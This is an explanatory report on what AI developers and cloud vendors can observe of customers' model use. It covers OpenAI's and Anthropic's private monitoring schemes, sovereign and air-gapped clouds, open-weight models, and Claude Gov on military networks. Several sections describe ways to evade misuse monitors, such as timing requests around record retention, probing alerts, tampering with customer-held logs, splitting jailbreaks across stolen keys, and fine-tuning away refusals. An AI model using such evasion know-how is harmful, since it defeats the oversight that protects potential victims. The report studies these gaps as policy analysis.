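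According to The Next Web, Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, and *The Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as an attempt to win customers unhappy with Anthropic's rule. Gogia said at the time that the companies differed over who would investigate. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer.

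Anthropic soon moved much closer to OpenAI's position. Bloomberg reported its plans the day after OpenAI's preview, and on 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic had developed it with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its advisers included a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks.

With EFS, a request goes through these steps:

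1. The model answers, and the system places the prompt and response in cloud storage that the customer controls. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic's examples include attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs that someone is using stolen credentials.
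3. If the systems detect a worrying pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the report and can look up the conversations in its own storage.

The two designs are similar, though they differ in what the developer learns:

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the records? | In storage the customer controls or, in the second option, on OpenAI's machines | In the customer's own cloud storage |
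| Who holds the encryption keys? | The customer, for records on OpenAI's machines, according to the August preview | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What reads the records? | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or those run by AWS or Google when they host the model |
| What does the customer receive? | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
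| What does the developer receive? | The alert's category and severity | The announcement mentions only alerts to the customer |
| Can the provider's staff read the records? | Only if the customer shares them, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | No, according to Anthropic |

Anthropic lists customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so the last answer in the EFS column may depend on which ones the customer has turned on.

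It is also unclear how long customers must keep the records. The DeepLearning.AI analysis expected the 30-day requirement to remain, but The Stack reported that customers could follow their own retention policies. A short retention period would limit what the system could detect, because an attacker could wait for the record of the first question to expire before asking the second.

### How far each system has been rolled out

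EFS had entered public beta by 24 November, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). Pogorelec adds that eligible customers can use it on Anthropic's own platform, the AWS version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data.

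Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR while it prepared EFS. This temporary arrangement covers their internal business applications, and some products built on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic can withdraw it, including in response to misuse, and its usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply.

On Bedrock, AWS offers eligible Fable 5 and 5.1 customers zero data retention through 31 December 2026. After that date, it will keep all of their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS says the plan is for EFS to let customers use their own storage and keys for those checks.

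By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as an option. Customers must set up their own storage and meet other technical and operational requirements. The documentation also refers readers to an appendix of the technical white paper, so OpenAI appears to have released the paper, at least to customers. The documentation doesn't show how many customers use the system.

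### When OpenAI can keep records anyway

OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a customer for a particular model, but it must first notify the customer in writing. It can then apply one of two arrangements.

Under *Private Retention*, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. For at least some services, it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. No employee may read them unless the law requires it. In its August preview, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to records stored on its machines, but the documentation's short description of Private Retention doesn't mention this. If OpenAI can decrypt the logs to comply with the law, it relies partly on policy to keep its employees from reading them.

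OpenAI may impose *Safety Retention* if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers detect as potentially breaking its rules, and its staff may read that content. Retention of other content doesn't change.

Safety Retention lets OpenAI investigate a suspicious customer it couldn't investigate under zero data retention (ZDR), but it has two weaknesses. It can't recover text OpenAI has already discarded, so the investigation covers only what the customer does next. The customer also receives notice in advance, so someone planning an attack could stop or switch providers before OpenAI kept anything. The notice might still disrupt the attack, and it lets innocent customers stop sending confidential material before the new terms apply.

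Safety Retention also depends on classifiers to choose what to keep. If OpenAI applied it to the person asking the two research questions, and a classifier checked each question separately, it might flag neither. OpenAI would need another automated system to connect the questions before its reviewers had anything to read.

### Software that scans records must be able to read them

Both companies promise that their employees can't read the records. The DeepLearning.AI analysis points out that this is different from promising that their systems can't read them. Software has to decrypt the text to check it for attacks, even if the text is in the customer's storage.

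The customer could block the detection system from its storage or keys, but that would end the monitoring the developer wants in return for access to the model. So customers still have to trust the software to report only what the developer has said it will.

An alert can reveal a lot about a customer's work even if it contains no text. If OpenAI receives the label "cyberattack, high severity" for a law firm's account, it learns something about the firm's work, though not which client the firm was advising. If OpenAI added a category for preparing a corporate takeover, for example, the same system could alert it to confidential deals. Nothing suggests that OpenAI plans to do this, but only the list of categories limits what the alerts can reveal. In August the DeepLearning.AI analysis reported that neither company had published its specific criteria or an independent audit of its design.

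Confidential computing could reduce the need for trust, because a customer could release its key only to a version of the detection program it had approved. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that such methods can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, without making routine human access the default.

The talk also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals. Updates are difficult because customers would have to approve each new version. OpenAI would want to change its detector quickly when attackers found a way round it, but a cautious customer would want time to examine the change first. Publishing the detector's code would make the change easier to examine, but would also help attackers avoid detection.

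Appeals are difficult because OpenAI can't read the text that caused an alert. Suppose a security company uses a model to test a client's defences, with the client's permission, and this triggers a cyberattack alert. OpenAI could suspend the company based on the alert alone, or it could ask for an explanation. The company can share the relevant conversations, but OpenAI then has to consider whether the company has edited them or left some out. OpenAI could check for edits if it had kept a digital fingerprint of each exchange, though its August preview doesn't mention such a check.

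### When the customer is the misuser

Alerts to the customer are most useful when the customer is the victim. Suppose a thief steals the access key of the contractor in the earlier example and uses it to plan an attack. An alert would let the contractor's security team cancel the key. Alerts also help if an employee misuses the account or an AI agent breaks into an internal database. In these cases, the contractor may be better able than Anthropic to investigate, because it knows who was working that day and what they were supposed to be doing.

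But the contractor must have staff available to respond to alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank already has a team for this, but a small company might leave the alert unread for days while the thief keeps using the key.

If the contractor itself is planning the attack, it has no reason to act on the alert. It might use alerts to test its methods, changing its requests until the alerts stopped. Because it controls the storage, it might also try to delete or alter records before the software scans them. The developer could try to prevent this tampering by scanning records as they arrive and refusing to answer requests when the storage is unavailable.

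PSP offers more protection in this situation because OpenAI also receives a signal and can decide whether to act on it. Anthropic's announcement says the customer's staff "take it from there" after an alert, but it doesn't say whether Anthropic is also notified. Anthropic can still run its classifiers on individual requests and enforce its rules, but it may not know that the system has connected several requests into a pattern.

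Both companies reduce this risk by choosing who may use the systems. A regulated bank with a long relationship with Anthropic is unlikely to be a front for a criminal gang. Knowing the customer well is less reassuring when the customer is a government agency or its contractor, because the disputed activity may be the agency's official work.

Neither system seems likely to help with the contractor that uses a model to translate intercepted family phone calls. Anthropic's published examples of serious misuse are cyberattacks, biological threats and stolen credentials, while OpenAI's include probing safeguards and disguising threats as research. Neither company mentions mass surveillance, though these are only examples. If the software did recognise the pattern, the detailed alert would go to the contractor, which already knows how it is using the model. OpenAI would receive a category and a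 severity, and Anthropic might receive nothing.

### Attacks spread across several customers

An attacker can also divide work among accounts at different companies. Suppose an attacker steals API keys from ten businesses and makes 500 jailbreak attempts, 50 through each business's account. If each business encrypts its records with its own key, a program that reads one set of records at a time would find 50 similar requests in each set but wouldn't link the ten sets.

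To make that connection, the program would have to take some data out of each customer's storage, such as a fingerprint of each prompt or a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compare it with data from other customers. The developer would then be keeping information derived from customer content, even if it kept no prompts. Both companies say they need to detect activity across accounts, but neither explains in its announcements how it would do this for customers with separate storage.

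Cloud platforms divide the records further. When a customer uses EFS on Bedrock or on Claude managed by Google, the cloud company operates the safeguards and, as Pogorelec reports, all the data stays in its environment. If an attacker split requests among Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, each company would therefore monitor only the requests it received. To connect the requests, the companies would have to share alerts or other information about customers' use.

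## What can a vendor see when the customer runs the system?

Every safeguard described so far relies on software that the developer or a cloud company operates and that can read the customer's requests. A customer can avoid most of that software by running the system itself. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example starts translating recorded phone calls itself instead of using its contractor. It could install a cloud company's equipment in its own building, or use a sovereign cloud, a service designed to keep data, staff or legal control within one country or region. It could also buy a system with no outside connection, or download an open-weight model.

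Governments and companies usually choose these arrangements because they worry about foreign governments, not because they want to escape an acceptable use policy.

### Why customers want distance from the vendor

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities order a provider to hand over data it stores abroad if the data are in the provider's "possession, custody or control". According to Mondaq's *Cloud Usage and Digital Sovereignty*, practical control is enough, even if the data are in a Swiss or other European data centre. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate, adds that investigators first need a warrant from a US judge.

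Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has given intelligence agencies broader power to obtain the data of foreigners outside the United States. They do not need a warrant for each target. The University of Cologne's *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage*, a legal opinion for the German interior ministry, explains that a court sitting in secret instead certifies the general conditions once a year.

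On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported that he was under oath. The Sénat's summary of the inquiry's findings, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, quotes his answer: "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I cannot guarantee it").

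Known disclosures of customer data to foreign authorities are rare. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and AWS testified under oath to an inquiry by France's Assemblée nationale (*Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said the company had never given foreign authorities a French public-sector customer's data. She mentioned one case in the past three years that involved a private company. AWS said it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Outsiders cannot fully check these statements, because US law restricts what companies may publish about FISA orders. Google's representative said its report gives only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

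Some governments don't want to depend on these assurances. In May 2026 the Dutch government blocked the US company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which hosts the national digital identity system (Jones Day, *Dutch Government Blocks U.S. Acquisition of Cloud Provider*, 2026). Dutch lawmakers had feared that US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to obtain the data. A month earlier, the government had agreed terms that allow but don't require its departments to use StackIT, a German cloud platform (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

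Storing data in a particular country does not by itself limit what the vendor can see. If the ministry moves its recordings from a Microsoft data centre in Virginia to one in Paris, Microsoft still operates the machines, collects the same usage metadata and has the same contractual rights. Only technical barriers or a change of operator would reduce its access. De Bilbao named three situations in which Microsoft could not supply data even if a court ordered it to: when the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault, when it uses confidential computing, and when the data are in a partner's cloud that meets a strict French security standard. In each case, Microsoft would also find it hard to check the data for misuse.

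### The vendor's equipment in the customer's building

A vendor can manage cloud equipment on a customer's own premises. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes a "connected" version in which Google manages hardware installed in the customer's data centre. Customers can run Google's Gemini models on it and keep their prompts within the local network. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* covers protecting both the prompts and the model's parameters, which a customer could otherwise copy to run Gemini without paying. To manage the machines, Google needs at least some information about their condition, such as which parts are failing.

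AWS has similar products, called Outposts and Dedicated Local Zones. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Local, gives the customer more control. The customer buys the hardware from a reseller and owns it, but normally connects it to Microsoft's cloud for management. Microsoft says the customer's data stay on the premises, while its cloud stores "management data" such as billing, usage and the names of resources. Those names can reveal what the customer is doing. If the ministry called a virtual machine "intercepted-calls-west", Microsoft would receive that name even if it received none of the calls.

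Azure Local also sends telemetry, including performance data, to Microsoft. Microsoft says the telemetry starts when the customer registers the product and stops if the customer unregisters it. It also says that only employees with a legitimate business reason may view the data. Investigating a suspected violation might count as such a reason. Directions on Microsoft (2025) describes the need for an ongoing connection, if only for billing, as one of the main obstacles to selling Azure Local.

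### A sovereign cloud run by the vendor's local staff

In January 2026 AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg. It is physically separate from the rest of AWS, and customers need a new account to use it. Only employees who live in the EU control its daily operations. A German holding company owns it, and AWS has appointed an advisory board of five EU citizens, two of them unconnected with Amazon.

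AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, divides information into three groups:

- *Customer content*, such as the ministry's recordings, stays in the sovereign cloud unless the customer decides otherwise.
- *Customer-created metadata* also stays in the EU. It includes the names of files and storage folders, labels, permissions and settings.
- *Operational data*, such as internal system metrics, may leave the EU. AWS's global teams use it to plan capacity, monitor performance and maintain security.

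Under these rules, the name of a machine called "intercepted-calls-west" would stay within the EU, but AWS engineers in Seattle might learn how busy the servers were.

The sovereign cloud has its own billing and metering systems, so records of what each customer uses should normally stay with the European organisation. But that organisation is part of AWS, and its staff can measure the ministry's storage and computing much as AWS staff elsewhere measure other customers' use. The Nitro hardware prevents them from reading the memory of rented servers, as it does elsewhere. The arrangement mainly changes which AWS employees have the information, so an abuse investigator in the United States would probably have to ask a colleague in Germany for it.

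In the May 2026 hearing, AWS representative Arnaud David said that on principle AWS is not aware of how customers use its services. He was explaining why AWS could not tell whether a customer withdrawing its data was leaving for a competitor. AWS knew how much data the customer had withdrawn, because it charged for the transfer, but it did not know the customer's reason. AWS would also need to know a customer's reason to enforce a rule against mass surveillance.

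It is less certain that the separation would hold against the US government. The Dutch government commissioned a study from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which judged it unlikely that US authorities would obtain customers' data or that US sanctions would interrupt the service. CIO Platform's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk* (2026) notes that the lawyers did not examine AWS's technical or organisational measures. According to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government temporarily took the study offline, then republished it unchanged, telling parliament that people had been unsure how to interpret it.

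### A cloud run by a local partner

France encourages a stricter separation. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services that meet demanding security standards and are not subject to foreign laws. French ministries that buy commercial cloud services must choose a qualified one for especially sensitive data. Richard cites an official estimate that qualified services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones.

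A US company cannot qualify, so Google and Microsoft supply their technology to French companies that run the service. S3NS, which belongs to the defence company Thales and uses Google's software, obtained the qualification in December 2025. Google owns 5% of S3NS and has a non-voting observer's seat. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini created to run Microsoft's software, was still waiting for the qualification in May 2026.

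Google's representative at the hearing, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, explained how new software reaches S3NS:

1. Google places an update on a secure server that acts as a quarantine zone.
2. Thales, which has access to the code, examines it.
3. Thales alone decides whether and when to install it, even if the update fixes an urgent security flaw.

He said Google doesn't know what happens after it delivers the update. Thales has also added layers of security that Google cannot access.

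Bleu's machines have no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud, and Bleu bills and supports its own customers. Microsoft therefore receives neither the usage metadata nor the business records. If an engineer at the ministry reported a fault and mentioned the phone calls, the report would go to Bleu.

The partner could still monitor customers, because it operates the machines. But in S3NS's case the partner is Thales, whose largest shareholder is the French state. If a French ministry used the service for something Google forbids, Google would depend on a company partly owned by the same state to notice and report it.

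### An air-gapped installation

An air-gapped system can send nothing to the vendor automatically. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes Google's version as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The customer manages everything from inside, including Gemini models. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early users of Gemini on Google's on-premises systems.

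Microsoft offers "disconnected operations" for Azure Local, which moves the software that manages the system from Microsoft's cloud to the customer's building. Microsoft could not run its usual abuse monitoring on such a system from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same problem when their models run on classified US military networks.

Information can still reach the vendor across an air gap. Microsoft's *Disconnected operations overview* says the customer can collect logs when it needs help with a fault. Someone must then carry the logs out of the isolated network, which gives the customer a chance to inspect them and remove anything sensitive. When the customer requests an update, the vendor learns that the product is still in use. Vendor engineers who visit to install equipment may also learn things in conversation that a network connection would not have revealed.

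The vendor may learn the most before the sale. Gaynor (2026) reports in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* that customers must justify their business need to Microsoft and accept restrictions on hardware, licensing and support. Microsoft can therefore ask what the system is for and refuse the sale, but it cannot check the answer afterwards. If the ministry bought the system to translate diplomatic cables and later added phone calls, Microsoft's records would still show only the cables.

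### What could the vendor switch off?

A vendor that learns of misuse, perhaps from a newspaper, might want to stop the service. Its options depend on who operates the system:

| Arrangement | What the vendor could stop immediately | What it could withhold over time |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-managed equipment on the premises | Services that it controls remotely | Updates, repairs and support |
| Sovereign cloud run by its own staff | The customer's account | New software and services |
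| Cloud run by a local partner | Nothing directly, though the partner could close the account | Updates and new services for the partner |
| Air-gapped installation | Nothing over a network | Updates, licence renewals, spare parts and support |

European politicians call a vendor's power to shut off a system immediately a "kill switch", and fear that a US president could order a company to use it. De Bilbao called this extremely unlikely because it would be suicidal for Microsoft's business in Europe. Google's Geraud de Lescazes said his company's air-gapped product could not be cut off because it was already disconnected from outside networks.

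But US companies do refuse service when US law requires it. The inquiry's chairman asked about Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who is under US sanctions. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that Guillou could not currently open a Gmail account, even for private use.

AWS has promised customers of its European cloud 12 months' notice before it ends all or part of the service. Its EU staff also have a copy of the source code, which Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe* presents as a way to keep the service running in extreme circumstances. These measures protect customers as a group against a withdrawal from Europe. As AWS described it to the inquiry, the promise covers closing services and does not clearly prevent AWS from suspending an individual customer that breaks its rules.

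Withholding updates takes longer to have an effect, and the companies and their critics disagree about how much longer. Microsoft's technology director in France, Philippe Limantour, told the inquiry that a system without updates would not stop overnight and that serious risk would build up over six months or more. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, cited ANSSI's estimate that attackers take an average of five days to find and exploit a flaw. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if updates fail to arrive. An isolated network could probably last longer, because it is harder for attackers to reach.

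Withholding updates is a poor way to enforce a use policy. If Google suspected one S3NS customer of mass surveillance and stopped sending updates, it would weaken the security of every other customer, including any hospitals and banks. It would also confirm the French Senate inquiry's warning that using US technology through a French partner leaves France exposed to a cut-off.

### Open-weight models after the download

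Once the ministry has copied an open-weight model's files, it can run the model on its own servers with freely available software. It doesn't need an account or a licence check, and it receives no bill. The developer may have a record of the download, but the ministry could have obtained the files from someone who had already downloaded them. Updates are optional, and the developer can't shut the model off.

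The customer's copy of the model also runs without the classifiers that a developer uses alongside a hosted model. The developer's training may still make the model refuse some requests, but a customer who has the parameters can weaken those refusals with further training.

If the ministry runs the model on rented servers, the cloud company can still see the bill and the hardware signals described earlier, but not the prompts. The company learns more if the ministry picks the model from the company's own catalogue. De Bilbao said Microsoft's catalogue contains more than 11,000 models, including open-source ones. If the ministry chose one of these, Microsoft would know which one, and if Microsoft also hosted it as a managed service, Microsoft would receive the prompts.

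### What can a licence achieve?

Meta's Llama models are the best-known test of use restrictions on open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's policy prohibited military use and espionage, and the company said the army's use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the model. Meta had not detected the project, which came to light because the researchers described it in an academic paper. Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

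Later cases also became public without the developer's help. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found a program called PromptLock on a site where people upload suspicious files. The program used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write the code for a ransomware attack. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had made it as an experiment. Even if the attack had been real, OpenAI would have received no prompts to examine.

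In October 2025 Reuters used procurement notices, patents and research papers to show that the Chinese military and its suppliers were adopting models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the software for, so military use of R1 didn't break the licence. Some earlier DeepSeek models came with terms that forbade military use.

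Strangers can sometimes observe a self-run model when its developer can't. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers that ran open-weight models with a popular program called Ollama and were reachable from the public internet. The computers' owners had left Ollama open to outside connections. A careful customer would avoid this mistake, and an air-gapped network prevents such connections.

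A licence works best against a company that operates in public and has something to lose. Llama's licence requires companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and a company of that size would struggle to keep its use of the model secret for long. A breach can give the developer grounds to sue, or to ask a cloud company to stop offering a modified version. None of this is likely to deter a foreign army or a criminal gang. Even to act against the ministry, Meta would first need evidence of what the ministry was doing on its own servers.

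### How much does monitoring hosted models still achieve?

In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best hosted models. If Anthropic or OpenAI closes someone's account, that person can therefore switch to a model roughly as capable as the best hosted ones were earlier in the year. When hosted models gain a dangerous new ability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software, monitoring them may give defenders a few months before a similar ability becomes available without monitoring.

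Defenders can use that delay to repair the flaws. Attackers also continue to use hosted models, as in the operation Anthropic documented in September 2026. Running a large open-weight model takes technical skill and several expensive GPUs, and an attacker who rents those GPUs creates an account and a payment record with a cloud company.

The delay does not matter for tasks that older models can already do. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model that anyone can download and that can transcribe dozens of languages. Many open-weight models can translate the transcripts. The ministry could process its phone calls on its own servers with these models. It might lose some accuracy by not using the newest hosted models, but no AI developer could see what it was doing.

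## What can AI developers see on classified military networks?

Even a developer that never releases its model's parameters may be unable to see how a customer uses the model. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security agencies, is a well-documented example because a 2026 lawsuit made many details of the arrangement public.

The dispute concerned two restrictions. Anthropic did not allow the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department designated the company a "supply chain risk" and excluded it from military systems.

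Anthropic sued in two courts. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She decided the case without a trial, relying on facts that neither side disputed, several of which concern what Anthropic can observe.

### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

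The department has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners. According to the order, a new model goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The department and outside cloud companies test the model's security and behaviour, partly with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
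3. The department approves the model and puts it into use. Anthropic cannot view the prompts, change the model or shut it down.
4. If Anthropic trains a newer model, the department tests that one too and decides when to replace the old one.

Claude Gov has a more limited monitor than the commercial version of Claude. The monitor records risk scores for prompts but cannot block prompts or affect the model's answers. Anthropic has no access to the scores, so it cannot use them to identify possible violations of its rules.

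By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one. It allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

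Anthropic can still influence the model by training it before delivery. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests will still refuse them on a network its developer can't access. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and its partners to fix it.

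Refusals are less useful for enforcing the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, because the transcript of a phone call may not reveal whose call it is.

Most of this account comes from sworn statements by Anthropic executives, who had good reason to play down the company's access. But the government, which operates the systems and was trying to show that Anthropic was dangerous, offered no evidence contradicting the account. That makes it more credible than a company's ordinary public statements.

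### Could Anthropic learn of a use in other ways?

Despite this lack of access, an Anthropic executive questioned a particular military use of Claude in a comment to one of the department's software suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the comment to news reports in Anthropic's submission to the appeals court. According to those reports, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about Claude's role in the 3 January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

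The two sides disagree about what the comment meant. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic had questioned a use that its contract clearly permitted. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the government's records did not show whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the work, the legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and neither side disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department the company had no objection.

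Contractors and journalists are plausible sources of information about how the military uses a model. A contractor's engineers know which military systems use the model and may tell the developer. But a developer might learn from either source that soldiers had used Claude during a raid and still not know whether it had translated radio messages or chosen targets.

Requests for exceptions could also reveal something about a planned use. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. But an agency that meant to break the rules secretly would not have called.

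Feedback from testing is a less controversial source of information. If testers complained that a model confused two dialects of Arabic, for example, Anthropic could guess that the department wanted it for translation, but not whose words it would translate.

Asking questions turned out to be risky for Anthropic, because Michael cited the executive's comment as one reason for treating the company as a threat to national security. Lin rejected the idea that a supplier becomes a potential adversary by asking probing questions. Other suppliers may still hesitate to ask them, and developers that can't see the prompts would then lose one of their few sources of information.

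### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February 2026, the same day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

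The department can use OpenAI's models only through a cloud service, and OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs safeguards it calls its "safety stack", including classifiers it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this design lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

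A classified cloud serves its users over a closed network, so cloud access alone doesn't let OpenAI's ordinary staff monitor use. The company needs cleared employees or an approved way of getting information out.

| | Claude Gov, before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the model? | The department, its contractors and cloud companies | OpenAI deploys it through a cloud service |
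| What monitors the prompts? | A program that records risk scores | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Can the developer see the results? | No | OpenAI claims it can verify compliance but does not describe what its staff receive |
| What does the contract permit? | Uses within Anthropic's policy, which bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with some specific limits |
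| Where does the information come from? | Facts that the government did not dispute in court | OpenAI's announcement |

### Could OpenAI's classifiers verify its limits?

Suppose a military analyst gives the model a month of location records from 500 phones and asks which owners meet regularly. A classifier could recognise that the analyst is tracking people and that there are many of them, but Anthropic would learn neither fact from Claude Gov.

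But the contract restricts surveillance of "U.S. persons or nationals", so the classifier would also need information about who owned the phones. American addresses in the records would be a strong clue. If the records contained only serial numbers and foreign coordinates, and the department kept the owners' names in a separate database, the classifier might have no information about whether the restriction applied.

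The analyst's purpose would also matter, because the contract bars "deliberate" tracking and requires intelligence work involving private information to follow rules about foreign intelligence purposes. An analyst looking for foreign spies could make the same request as one looking for the organisers of a protest. The paperwork authorising the search might show the analyst's purpose, but the analyst doesn't need to give the paperwork to the model.

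The department could also divide the work between several systems. Ordinary software could collect the records and match them to names, and the model could then write a short profile of each person. OpenAI's classifiers might detect only 500 harmless-looking writing tasks unless the company connected the requests or knew what the other software was doing.

To keep its models out of autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies mainly on running them only in the cloud, because it believes fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. This should prevent the department from installing an OpenAI model in a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection. But a model in the cloud could still produce a list of targets, which another system could send to weapons that remain connected.

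A classifier might detect the list of targets, but any approval by an officer would happen outside the model. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". To check compliance, OpenAI would therefore need to know which weapon was involved, which rules applied to it and whether anyone had reviewed the targets. The ban on high-stakes automated decisions raises similar problems, because it depends on whether the rules require a person to approve the decision.

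The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This restriction should be much easier to check, because OpenAI could look for an NSA account without judging anyone's purpose. OpenAI would find it harder to notice an NSA analyst asking a colleague in another part of the department to run a search.

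OpenAI's classifiers could therefore identify suspicious requests, and its cleared staff could ask about them. This is much better than receiving no information, but checking compliance with the restrictions on surveillance and weapons would often require facts that only the department has.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI's announcement includes excerpts from the contract but not the full text. It also leaves out several details that would help outsiders judge the claim of independent verification:

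- whether the classifiers can block a request or only record it
- who receives an alert, and whether OpenAI's cleared staff may read the prompt that caused it
- how long the system keeps prompts and classifier results
- whether the department can exclude OpenAI's staff from especially secret programmes
- whether a cleared researcher who finds a violation can describe it to executives who lack clearance.

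OpenAI has said it could end the contract in response to a violation, but its executives would struggle to make that decision if the only employees who knew what had happened were not allowed to tell them. If the department also controlled which records those employees could open, OpenAI's verification would not be very independent.

It is also unclear exactly which rules OpenAI would be checking. The company says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published excerpts give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but list the main surveillance statutes only by name and original year, and elsewhere refer simply to "applicable law". The contract may specify the current versions elsewhere, but the excerpts do not clearly do so.

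### Anthropic's criticism and OpenAI's reply

In an internal memo of 27 February, which the news site The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement with the department "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about the issues, as the district court recounts. He wrote the memo in anger, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's safeguards may be better than he suggested, but its announcement contains no test results that would refute him.

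Anthropic's other objection would apply even if the classifiers were perfect. The company told the department that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might buy location data from commercial brokers and use AI to build profiles of millions of Americans. If that were lawful, a contract allowing all lawful uses would permit it, and monitoring would find no violation.

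OpenAI's announcement responded to Anthropic's public objections by saying that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. On 2 March OpenAI added contract language that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. This addresses much of the gap in the example, though it is debatable whether "deliberate" surveillance includes collecting data on Americans while looking for someone else.

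OpenAI also criticised other developers for weakening their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. Lin's findings support this criticism as it applies to Anthropic's monitoring. Claude Gov has a monitor, but Anthropic cannot read its results, so it depends on the contract.

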